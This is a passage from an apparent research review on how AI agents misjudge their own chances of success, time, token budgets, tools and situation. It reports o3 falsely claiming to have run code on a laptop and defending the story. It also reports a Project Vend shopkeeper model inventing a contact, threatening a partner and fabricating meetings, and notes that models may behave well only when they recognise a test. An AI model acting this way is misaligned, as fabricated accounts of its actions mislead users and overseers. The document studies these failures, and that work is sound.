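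Every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the ninth job. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth job it accepted about half of the offers and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned roughly nothing. Both models' decisions closely followed their estimates, so the losses came from inflated probabilities rather than poor reasoning about them. An agent that trusted a separate predictor with the same bias would make the same bad choices.

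The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues from GitHub with tests that show whether a fix works. Ten models had up to 70 tool calls per task and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after each one. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their estimates separated the two groups better early in a task than late. Models that reason before they answer did no better than the others.

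The instructions in the second and third experiments called the model "an LLM" or "an AI agent", so the overconfidence doesn't depend on the prompt leaving unclear who will do the task. Human programmers eventually fixed all of these issues, so a model that knows it is an AI could still be overconfident if it judges its chances by how often people succeed.

### Judging another run of the same model

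In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), one agent attempted a task and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. This is closer to an agent consulting a separate predictor, although the two share their parameters. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes an average of 107 lines across four files.

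The second agent gave its estimate at different points. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run it. During the attempt, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished change, and in one version it was told to search for bugs first.

| Model | Actual success | Before the attempt | Three quarters through | After the attempt | After searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
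| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini predicted 77% success for finished work that succeeded 22% of the time, and before the attempt it gave every task a near-100% chance of success. The reviewers' estimates also did little to distinguish failures from successes. Kaddour and colleagues measured this with the probability that a successful attempt gets a higher estimate than a failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For estimates made after the attempt, this probability was between 0.51 and 0.58. For estimates made before the attempt, it was slightly higher for all three models, even though the forecaster had less information, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

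A finished change can mislead a reviewer. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. A forecaster that saw only the task gave the agent a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on an exact internal name that the agent would have trouble finding. A reviewer that saw the finished change found it sensible and gave it 82%, but the change didn't work. Tidy code is good evidence of success when a person wrote it, because it usually comes from someone who understood the problem, but a language model can write tidy code without having found the right name.

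Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, below the actual success rate of 27%. Its confidence fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded, so the drop didn't come from recognising which attempts were failing. Errors and repeated attempts in the log may have made the work look like it was going badly. The prompt at this stage also told the forecaster to look for signs of confusion, which alone could have lowered its estimates.

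For all three models, telling the reviewer to search for bugs brought predicted success closer to actual success than the ordinary estimates made before or after the attempt. GPT's and Claude's estimates three quarters of the way through the attempt were better calibrated still. In one task, an agent had added a missing field to a list in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the field again and gave it 25%, and the change did fail. For Gemini and Claude, the new instructions lowered estimates more for failed attempts than for successful ones, though neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. GPT's estimates fell by 11 or 12 points for both, so a statistical correction of its ordinary estimates worked much better than the search for bugs.

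Favouritism towards the model's own work doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's changes higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, and all the estimates were too high. The flattering shift that appears when a question says "you" can't explain these results either, because the forecasters were assessing another agent's work.

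### Estimating time in seconds

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gave four models 68 tasks that they could answer in a single response, ranging from a "hello world" program to essays and a program that searches text for patterns. It asked the models "How long will it take you to complete this?" and measured the time from sending the request to receiving the whole answer.

| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation with actual time |
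|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The correlations for Qwen and OLMo were too weak to distinguish from zero. Garikaparthi explains the long estimates by noting that models have read how long things take people but can't observe their own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on a fast processor and twenty on a home computer, and the prompt doesn't indicate which one is in use.

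The size of the error doesn't fit the idea that GPT-5 simply gives the time a person would need, though. GPT-5 took about 19 seconds for a typical task, so an estimate six times too long is roughly two minutes. A person could write a "hello world" program in that time, but harder tasks, such as writing an essay or a search program, would take a person far longer than GPT-5 estimated. GPT-5 may start from a human duration and shorten it too little, or its estimates may reflect imprecise information about how long AI systems take to respond.

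Human durations explain the two small models' estimates even less well. OLMo's estimates were 1.8 times the actual time on easy tasks but 0.39 times the actual time on the hardest ones, where a person would have needed hours. A model that gives similar numbers for every task will overestimate quick tasks and underestimate slow ones, so the short estimates are weak evidence about whom OLMo took "you" to be.

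GPT-5 seemed to judge duration partly by difficulty. Garikaparthi selected 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder took less time, usually because it needed a short, constrained answer while the easier one invited a long text. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two of the 11 pairs. A model's time depends largely on how much it writes, so difficulty is a less reliable guide to it than to how long a person will take. Eleven pairs are too few to tell how general this is, and GPT-4o got about half of them right.

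More reasoning made GPT-5's estimates look better. The median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 7.8 at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 at the highest, mainly because the answers took longer, which brought the actual times closer to the estimates. Qwen's estimates were already too short and didn't account for the time it spent reasoning, so more reasoning made them look worse, and the ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.59. The ratio can therefore change because the runtime changes, even if the model is no better at predicting how long it will take.

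Six tasks with tools show the same pattern on a longer timescale. GPT-5 finished all of them in 41 to 75 seconds, and its estimates were about 6 to 26 times as long. Whether GPT-4o's estimates were too long or too short depended heavily on the length of the run. They were 11 and 15 times too long for two tasks that lasted about ten seconds, but too short for three of the four tasks that ran for about ten minutes. Its estimate for the fourth was double the actual time.

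### Estimating time in minutes and hours

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing collections, including exam questions, programming, office work on a computer and AI research. The agent gave a forecast in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit or requested duration.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Share of forecasts too long | Average ratio of forecast to runtime | Typical miss |
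|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

A forecast that is twice too long and one that is twice too short cancel out in the average ratio, but the typical miss counts each as an error of a factor of two. This is why Astra and Fable could have only a mild bias even though their individual forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of nearly three. Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would remove its bias but leave many large errors.

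The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents. Fable's forecasts were the least biased largely because Fable took the longest, and Sol's were the most biased because Sol was the fastest. This doesn't mean that the agents gave the same answer for every task. To check how well the forecasts followed the length of the task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted

$$\log \hat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T + \varepsilon,$$

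where $\hat{T}$ is the forecast, $T$ the runtime and $\varepsilon$ the remaining error. If $\beta$ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. If it is 0, the forecast doesn't depend on the length of the task. The estimates of $\beta$ were 0.89 for Sol and Fable and 1.12 for Astra. In an earlier study with older agents, which had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, it was only about 0.2, and most forecasts were near an hour and a half.

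People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. The agents overestimate instead, but their errors could still come from human forecasts, because a forecast that is too short for a person can be much too long for an agent. For example, training text in which programmers promise a fix by the afternoon could lead an agent to predict hours for a fix that takes it six minutes.

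### Do models confuse their own time with a human's?

In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this more directly by changing only the actor in the question. They asked two models, Fable 5 and Sol, how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Across 4,100 fresh sessions, Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by about 10%, much less than changing the actor did.

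For one large program, a compiler for the language Lua, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work, for a skilled human. If the models had read "you" as a skilled human, the two estimates should have been about equal. The models sometimes named a program's original author when they estimated the human's time. When they explained their estimates for themselves, they listed the steps of the work and never mentioned being AI agents. Even so, they predicted they would be slightly faster than AI agents in general.

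The distinction was clearer on longer tasks. The models predicted no speed advantage over a human on short tasks, but predicted that they would be about ten times as fast on long ones. They predicted that the human would be faster at tasks that require operating a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. Their forecasts for themselves were also more accurate on longer tasks. The models may start from human durations and correct for being an AI mainly when the task is large, which would explain this pattern. It would also help explain why Garikaparthi found such long estimates for tasks that take seconds, although he tested other models.

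The study thus shows that these two models don't completely confuse "you" with a human, but it doesn't show where their time estimates come from. A model can estimate that it will be faster than a person and still derive that estimate from a person's time. The study also put the question directly to the model, as "you", in a fresh session. The result therefore doesn't carry over to an agent that sends "How long will this take me?" to a separate predictor, which might well interpret "me" as a human.

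### Tokens and other budgets

Models underestimate how many tokens a task will use, so their overestimates of time may not mean that they exaggerate the work involved. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models inspect the code for 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and predict how many tokens they would use to fix each issue. All eight predicted too few. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Token use often differed by a factor of two between runs of the same task, which limits how accurate any forecast could be.

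A general tendency to expect too much effort would have produced token estimates that were too high. One way to reconcile the two errors is to separate the amount of writing from its speed. If an agent writes $N$ tokens at a speed of $v$ tokens per second, it needs about $T = N/v$ seconds, not counting the time it waits for tools. With a hat on each forecast quantity,

$$\frac{\hat{T}}{T} = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}\cdot\frac{v}{\hat{v}}.$$

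Suppose a model predicts that a task will take half as many tokens and three times as long as it really does. Those forecasts are consistent only if the model assumes it works at one sixth of its real speed. Models may not calculate time this way, and the two studies measured tokens and time in different models. But because time equals tokens divided by speed, an agent that underestimates its speed enough can underestimate the tokens it needs and still overestimate the time. In one comparison by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable wrote about 80 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can type.

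Agents may underestimate their token use because their estimates are based on how a person would do the task. Most of an agent's tokens are input, because the model processes the whole history of its work again at every step, and Bai and colleagues found the largest underestimates for input. A person usually reads an opened file once, so an estimate based on human work would count the file once and miss the dozens of later readings. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would be hard to distinguish from plain optimism.

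The time a task would take a human is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use. Developers had sorted the tasks by how long a professional would need. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated over an hour used fewer than the average task rated under 15 minutes.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same optimism on a wider range of tasks. They recorded complete runs by five models in four settings, including a puzzle game and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, weeks and storage space. Then they replayed each run and asked the model at every turn how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all twenty combinations of model and setting, the model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it. On runs that were going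 to fail, models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping as soon as a model said "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### What the directions of the errors rule out

The next table compares the errors that each explanation would lead one to expect with the errors that the studies found.

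| Explanation | Chance of success | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses human durations | No clear prediction | Too long | No clear prediction |
| It assumes that the agent knows hidden facts | Too high | Too short | Too few |
| It expects typical human follow-through | Too low | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| It is generally optimistic | Too high | Too short | Too few |
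| **Usual finding** | Too high | Too long in large models, too short in two small ones | Too few |

No single explanation in the table fits all three columns. The use of human durations may still explain some of the time errors in large models, but not all of them, because GPT-5's estimates for many tasks were shorter than a person would need, and Fable and Sol gave different answers for a human and for themselves. It also doesn't explain why models overestimate how often they will succeed.

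The assumption of hidden knowledge is what the previous section called self-delusion, in which a predictor treats the choice of an action as a sign that the agent had good reason for it. This would make the predictor overconfident about success, but it can't be the main cause, because Barkan's models and Kaddour's forecasters were already overconfident before anyone had acted. The request itself might be evidence that a task is possible, since people rarely ask a programmer for something they consider impossible, but Barkan's prompts warned that some of the tasks were very hard or impossible. The assumption would explain why the Sonnet models gained confidence during a task even when they were failing, but not why confidence fell in Kaddour's experiment.

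Predictor-policy incoherence, where the predictor expects the agent to continue as a typical person would, should make forecasts too pessimistic on tasks that people often give up on. Neither of the two cases of underconfidence is good evidence of this. Claude Opus 4.5 became underconfident late in its attempts, but the prompt told it to look for signs of confusion. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's program-rebuilding study, Claude Opus 5 usually scored its own work more than ten points too low. But that work was already finished, so the model had no future effort to predict, and it passed about 97% of the tests on average, so an estimate could be much further below the true score than above it. Older models in the same study scored themselves about 20 points too high.

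Predictors may still sometimes make that mistake. A test would need to vary whether people usually finish a given kind of task, and none of the experiments did. Strong optimism could also hide a smaller error in the other direction.

General optimism would explain the model's estimates of success and tokens, but it would explain the time estimates only if the model also underestimates its speed. Together, the two would explain most of the results for large models without assuming that the model is confused about who is acting. The optimism could still come partly from a default assumption that the actor is human. Written accounts of software repairs mostly end with a working fix, and a model that judged its chances by those accounts would expect to succeed too. To test this, an experimenter could ask the model how likely "you", an AI agent and a skilled human are to succeed, as the preliminary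 time study did for time, and compare each answer with measured results. Blandfort and Pawar made a similar comparison between a model and AI agents in general, but did not include a human.

### Missing feedback as another cause

A model may also be overconfident because, as Blandfort and Pawar pointed out, neither pre-training nor preference training rewards it for knowing its own tendencies. It could therefore misjudge its abilities even if it never mistook itself for a human.

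Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested whether feedback helps a model judge which questions it can solve. Before answering a question, the model had to decide whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. Prompts alone didn't make these decisions reliable in six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then had each model attempt every training question five times and used reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched the results. Qwen3-4B's score in mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 means perfect decisions. They measured the models' abilities again after training to avoid scoring decisions against out-of-date results, and found that on average the models had kept their ability to solve problems.

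The training method mattered, because models trained to imitate the correct decisions directly kept only about a third of their mathematical performance on average. When a model can no longer solve problems, its old self-assessment becomes wrong. This is a severe case of the difficulty that Blandfort and Pawar met when they trained models on the models' own records.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used feedback from whole tasks. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters played a text game about household chores and stated its confidence at every step. The training rewarded it with

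$$1 - (c - Y)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is highest when $c = p$, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. A measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model became no worse at the game.

Hathidara then found that the model could recognise, from the first step, many of the tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Its predictions are therefore more useful for deciding whether to begin a task than for deciding when to stop. A separate predictor could probably also learn to recognise tasks the agent will fail, because this only requires logs of which tasks the agent has failed before.

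These results show that models can learn to make better forecasts from feedback, but they don't prove that missing feedback caused the original errors, because training on measured results would also correct a model that had been judging itself by human standards. The models trained this way were also small. The strongest Claude models Barkan tested were less overconfident on single problems than the weaker ones, which suggests that ordinary development may already provide some of the missing feedback.

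Feedback on time appears to work less well when a model receives it only in the prompt. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, then gave it five new tasks. The average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, but the comparison isn't fair because the new tasks were different. Some estimates were still two to four times off.

### Why the results don't form a trend

The time errors of 6.1 for GPT-5, 3 for Sol and 1.3 for Fable are not reliable evidence of steady progress, because they were measured differently. Garikaparthi reported medians for single answers that took seconds, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko averaged over agents whose runs could last hours. Garikaparthi asked for estimates in seconds, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for minutes, and the unit may affect the size of a model's estimate. They also ran their agents at maximum reasoning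 effort, a setting that reduced GPT-5's apparent error simply by making it slower.

The studies of success are also hard to compare. Overconfidence is the gap between predicted and actual success, so a model that predicts 70% on every task can look well calibrated on an easy set of tasks and overconfident on a hard one. Barkan's models estimated their own chances after every tool call, while Kaddour's forecasters looked at another agent's work at three points. This could explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other, but the models, tasks and prompts also differed.

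An agent's speed depends on the system it runs on as well as the model. If a provider moves the model to faster hardware, the same forecast will overestimate the time by even more. An agent that needs a reliable estimate should look up how long similar tasks took on its current system and include those times when it asks a separate predictor.

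## What the agent is assumed to have and to lack

A forecast of success depends partly on what the predictor assumes the agent has, such as tools, accounts, a body and a memory of earlier work. If it assumes the agent has a programmer's laptop, it will forecast success for plans that the agent can't carry out, and if it assumes the agent is a chatbot that can only talk, it will forecast failure for plans that would have worked.

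### A laptop that did not exist

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without giving it any tools. When a request, such as one for a large prime number, called for running a program, the model often claimed to have run one. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. In one of them, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the numbers into its answer. When a user pointed out a wrong result, the model tended to defend its story, for example by blaming a copying mistake.

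Transluce proposed several explanations. Any language model can invent facts, and an assistant may go along with a user who assumes that it ran some code. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, so a model gets no reward for admitting that it can't solve a problem. A model that learned to solve problems with tools may keep the habit when it no longer has them. OpenAI's system also removed the model's private reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had found a number, the model had no record and had to make up a plausible account. In ordinary text, somebody who reports a computed number usually has a computer, which may be why the account included a laptop.

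OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) confirms that both models use Python, web browsing and memory as part of their reasoning. It also indicates that o3 makes more claims overall. On a set of questions about people, o3's accuracy was 59% and its rate of invented answers was 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for its predecessor, o1. The laptop claim could be one result of this tendency.

The loss of familiar tools is probably only part of the explanation. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with tools made models more prone to tool hallucination, in which a model acts as if it had a tool it lacks. Reinforcement learning on pure mathematics, without tools, had the same effect. The problem also grew when models learned to reason from another model's examples or had a reasoning mode switched on. Controlled comparisons suggested that the cause was reasoning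 itself, more than reinforcement learning in general.

The o3 claims were about past actions, but the same assumption would also spoil a plan. An agent that plans to test the clean-up script on its laptop first is relying on a safety check that will never happen.

### The shopkeeper who promised to deliver in person

The model that promised to deliver goods in a blazer and tie was Claude Sonnet 3.7. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It could search the web, email a simulated wholesaler, chat with customers and change prices. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long to read at once.

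In the system prompt, Anthropic told the model "You are a digital agent" and explained that people at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, could restock the vending machine for an hourly fee. But Anthropic also called the model the machine's "owner" and gave it a name, an e-mail address and a "home office", and most owners of such businesses in the training text are people.

The trouble began on 31 March 2025, when the model described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, the model threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it made the promise to deliver in person. Employees objected that a language model can't wear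 clothes, and the model tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, invented a meeting in which security had explained the confusion as a prank, and went back to normal.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. It mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive, since the model had been told it was using e-mail when it was using the chat service Slack. The order of events also fits the idea that a predictor treats its own earlier text as evidence about the author. Once the model had claimed in the conversation to have signed a contract in person, a human shop owner became a more likely author of the next message. This explanation is a guess about a single episode with an older model.

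The episode shows that a model told it is a digital agent may still not plan as one. It could have asked Andon Labs to move the goods, but it promised a delivery that only a person could make.

Agents also assume that they have information a person would have. In the AI Village, a project that sets groups of agents to work on open-ended goals, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, they had made up most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached anybody. A person writing to a charity normally has its address. But a language model will also produce a plausible address just because the form has a field for one, so this doesn't show that the agents took themselves for people.

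### Denying a tool that is there

The opposite error can come from assistant training data, where stock disclaimers such as "I don't have access" are far more common than in ordinary text. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, measured the damage such phrases can do. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on simulated office tasks mixed with public collections of tool-use dialogues. Then they gave it 400 simple requests, each with a suitable tool.

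The original model used the tool on all 400 requests. The trained one made no call on 374 of them, and in 255 of those it claimed not to have the tool it had been given. In most of the rest it worked out the answer in prose. The researchers traced this to about 780 dialogues in one public collection that contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". The phrases were presumably true in many of those dialogues, but the model learned to use them for almost any request that looked like a computation. Its nearly perfect results on the office tasks did not reveal the problem.

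After the researchers removed the refusals, the model called the tool on all 400 requests again. But it became worse at recognising requests that none of its tools could handle. The original model correctly declined 213 of 240 such requests, and the retrained model declined 180. For instance, when asked for an external rate of return, the retrained model used a tool that calculates the internal rate of return.

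Kovalenko and Redchych then tried two ways of teaching the model when to decline. Training on examples in which the necessary tool was missing left the number of declined requests at 180. In another small model, Falcon3-3B, the same examples cut tool calls on unfamiliar shopping tasks from 6.2 per task to 0.01. Examples in which a tool almost fitted the request worked better. The first model declined 215 requests after training on them, but it asked for confirmation less often before irreversible actions with unfamiliar tools. So training can easily make a small model more or less willing to use tools without teaching it which tools it has. None of the models in the study had more than 4 billion parameters.

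Larger models can deny an ability for a different reason. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions from ten fields, each once without a tool and once with a tool from the same field that could not answer it. They then repeated the test with an instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer.

| Model | Correct without a tool | Correct with an unneeded tool | Called the unneeded tool | Correct with the tool and the instruction |
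|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Flash-Lite could name the anemometer, the instrument that measures wind, when it had no tools, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the list of tools as a description of itself. Llama's problem was partly different, because it called the useless tool in three quarters of cases.

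A successful tool call earlier in the conversation didn't reliably help. The models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost, but lost 232 others. The instruction helped much more, but it reduced how often GPT-OSS used a tool it needed, from 94.4% of cases to 72.4%. Paturi and colleagues ran each question only once per condition and had a Gemini model judge the answers, but neither choice seems likely to explain a drop of 76 points.

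An agent that consults a separate predictor can correct the predictor's default assumption that "I" is a human by pasting its list of tools into the query. These results suggest this is risky, because the predictor may treat the list as everything the agent can do. The query could add that the agent can also write code and reason for itself. Nobody seems to have tested this with a predictor, or measured how much text about older chatbots, which had no tools, contributes to such denials.

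### Levels of situational awareness

Researchers usually treat a model's knowledge of its tools and limits as part of situational awareness. *Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) divides situational awareness into five levels. The right-hand column applies them to an agent about to run the clean-up script.

| Level | What the system can do | What this could contribute before the script runs |
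|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Identify itself as an AI | No human will be typing the password |
| Context recognition | Tell an evaluation from real use | The server may be a test copy |
| Training awareness | Understand how developers trained it | Training may have rewarded it for guessing |
| Strategic awareness | Reason about how its outputs affect its own future | The script may stop the process it runs on |
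| Self-modelling | Predict its own behaviour and limitations | It may keep retrying if the script stalls |

Sahoo and colleagues worry mainly about deception, since a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. They argue that better reasoning will move models up the levels. A model that generalises from many conversations can learn to recognise an evaluation, and one that looks for the best explanation of its own habits can work out how it was trained. It can then deduce what would happen to it if it failed a test. Modelling itself requires all these kinds of reasoning together. Because rules of inference work the same way on any subject, Sahoo and colleagues conclude that nobody can improve a model's general reasoning while guaranteeing that its reasoning about itself won't improve.

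Good reasoning still needs correct premises, however, and an agent can't determine by logic alone whether it has a database password. In one of their examples, a model observes that it has no internet access and no memory between conversations, and concludes that it is a language model with fixed training data and no lasting state. An agent with a web browser and a notes file could pick up the same premises from text about chatbots, reason correctly from them, and still reach a false conclusion about what it can do.

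Models may not reach the levels in order. Sahoo and colleagues consider current models reliable at self-recognition and beginning to manage context recognition. But when Blandfort and Pawar measured self-modelling by asking models to predict their own behaviour, the frontier models did no better than the smaller ones.

### What AwarenessBench measures

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 14,381 items. Four of its tasks test self-awareness. The most relevant, Minimal Self, has 1,456 two-option questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024). Some are about human defaults, such as whether "you" need three meals a day. Others are about influence on the world, such as whether "you" would persuade someone better with thoughtful messages or with good looks.

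The models averaged about 81%, where guessing would give 50%. Li, Xu and colleagues suspect that safety training and system prompts helped. Some companies use system prompts to tell their models to acknowledge that they lack human experiences. A model could therefore do well on the test because it has learned the right disclaimers.

The test also can't measure whether a model treats the actor as human by default, because the system prompt specifies that "you" means the AI itself. It measures the model's knowledge about AIs when the prompt identifies the actor as one, but an agent's query usually leaves this unclear.

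The answers marked correct also suit chatbots better than agents. Li, Xu and colleagues say a model should know that it has no body and no direct way to perceive or act. This is accurate for a chatbot, but an agent with a command line can act on the world. One sample question asks whether the model can use the present conversation to change how it responds in future. An agent that saves notes can do this to some extent, though a plain chatbot can't, so an agent that answered accurately about itself might lose points. The researchers acknowledge that some of these items may need new answers for models built to play a role, and the same would apply to agents.

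The other self-awareness tasks are less relevant to an agent's needs. In the Knowledge Boundary task, a model answers 453 difficult exam questions and judges in a separate conversation whether it can solve each one. It gets a point when the judgment matches the result, so a model that solved very few questions could score well by always answering "no". In the Self-Recognition task, the model has to distinguish its own continuation of a text from one written by a human.

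The Self-Image task asks questions such as the model's favourite ice cream flavour ten times each. If $p_m$ is the share of the ten replies that give answer $m$, the score for the question is

$$\sum_m p_m^2.$$

Ten identical replies give a score of 1, and an even split between two flavours gives 0.5. The task measures stability, so a model that claims to love strawberry every time does as well as one that explains every time that it can't eat. A model that consistently believed it had a human body would pass. Models with higher overall scores tended to do worse on this task.

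Li, Xu and colleagues also tested 36 people. Even the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness. But this comparison left out Minimal Self and Self-Image, which don't transfer to people, and it gave people a perfect score for Self-Recognition because all three participants in a pilot had succeeded at it. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about whether models know their own limits. The median model beat people on only one task, telling whether a text came from a model's training, its evaluation or its ordinary use, which belongs to the level of context recognition.

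### Finding out which figure it controls

*Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* tests whether a model can work out who it is from the results of its own actions, whereas a multiple-choice test only shows which description of itself a model will select. The model has to reach a goal in a grid world, a simple environment made of squares, without being told which entity in the grid it controls. If there are four similar figures, the model can move left, see which figure moves left, and steer that one to the goal. People also solve the task by first identifying their figure and then steering it to the goal.

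GPT-4o did almost as well as possible. The reasoning model o4-mini failed, while o3, which the abstract describes as trained with more advanced methods such as backtracking, succeeded. So reasoning before acting doesn't always help a model find its place in an environment. The comparison doesn't show why the results differed, because the models also differ in many other ways.

This test is closer than AwarenessBench to the problem of Perry's shopper, who had to discover that the torn sack was his own. A model could have a complete map of the grid and know that it is an AI, and still not know which figure to move. The result also shows up in behaviour, since a model that picks the wrong figure doesn't reach the goal.

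Mistakes matter less in the grid, though, because every move shows at once which figure responds, and a wrong guess wastes only one turn. An agent that wrongly assumes it can type a password may not find out until its script is half finished. It can sometimes get the same quick feedback by first running harmless commands, such as one that shows which user account it is logged into and one that lists its permissions. A separate predictor can't run these commands, so the agent has to give it the results.

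Passing the grid test also doesn't mean that a model knows what tools it has. The reasoning model o3 passed, but an early version of it claimed to own a laptop. This suggests that working out which figure responds to a command is a separate ability from knowing what equipment is available, although the two results may come from different versions of o3.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They also read the model's internal activity and found a rough map that placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. Many moves that looked like mistakes made sense given this slightly inaccurate map. If a model's representation of its tools and permissions has similar errors, an agent that plans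 well could still choose a bad action because it is wrong about what it can do, and training it to plan better would not solve the problem.

### Knowing a fact and using it

A correct belief about the agent also has to influence its choice of action. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that tests of recall can give false confidence that it does. A language model keeps no state of its own between calls, so an agent has to rebuild its identity each time from its prompt, notes and logs. It may be able to state every fact about itself when asked, but when it chooses an action, those facts and its goal may not all influence the choice at once.

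The shopkeeper is a plausible example, since it could presumably have repeated when asked that it was a digital agent. A question such as "Are you a human?" can also put that fact into the context just before the model needs it, so testing an agent this way may reveal knowledge that it wouldn't have used on its own.

A better test would never mention what the agent is. An experimenter could give several copies of an agent the same task, vary whether they have a password, a notes file or a person to call, and check whether their plans change accordingly. If the agent consults a separate predictor, the experimenter could vary the same details in the query and compare the forecasts. If the predictor gives the script the same favorable forecast whether or not the agent has the password, it isn't using that fact, even if it correctly describes the agent as an AI when asked.

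## Predicting the side effects of the agent's actions

An agent can have every tool and permission a task requires and still break something unrelated to the task. A predictor that learned from people's accounts of their own actions may predict less damage than the agent will cause, because people usually check before they do anything drastic.

### A folder that may be in use

Suppose an agent that is short of disk space asks, "If I delete this folder, will anything break?" The numbers that follow are illustrative. Of all folders like this one, 30% are in use, and deleting one of those always breaks something. People delete 5% of the folders in use, by mistake, and 60% of the rest. If the predictor assumes that a person chose to delete the folder, its estimate of the risk is

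$$P(\text{in use} \mid \text{a person deletes it}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.70 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.015}{0.435} \approx 3.4\%.$$

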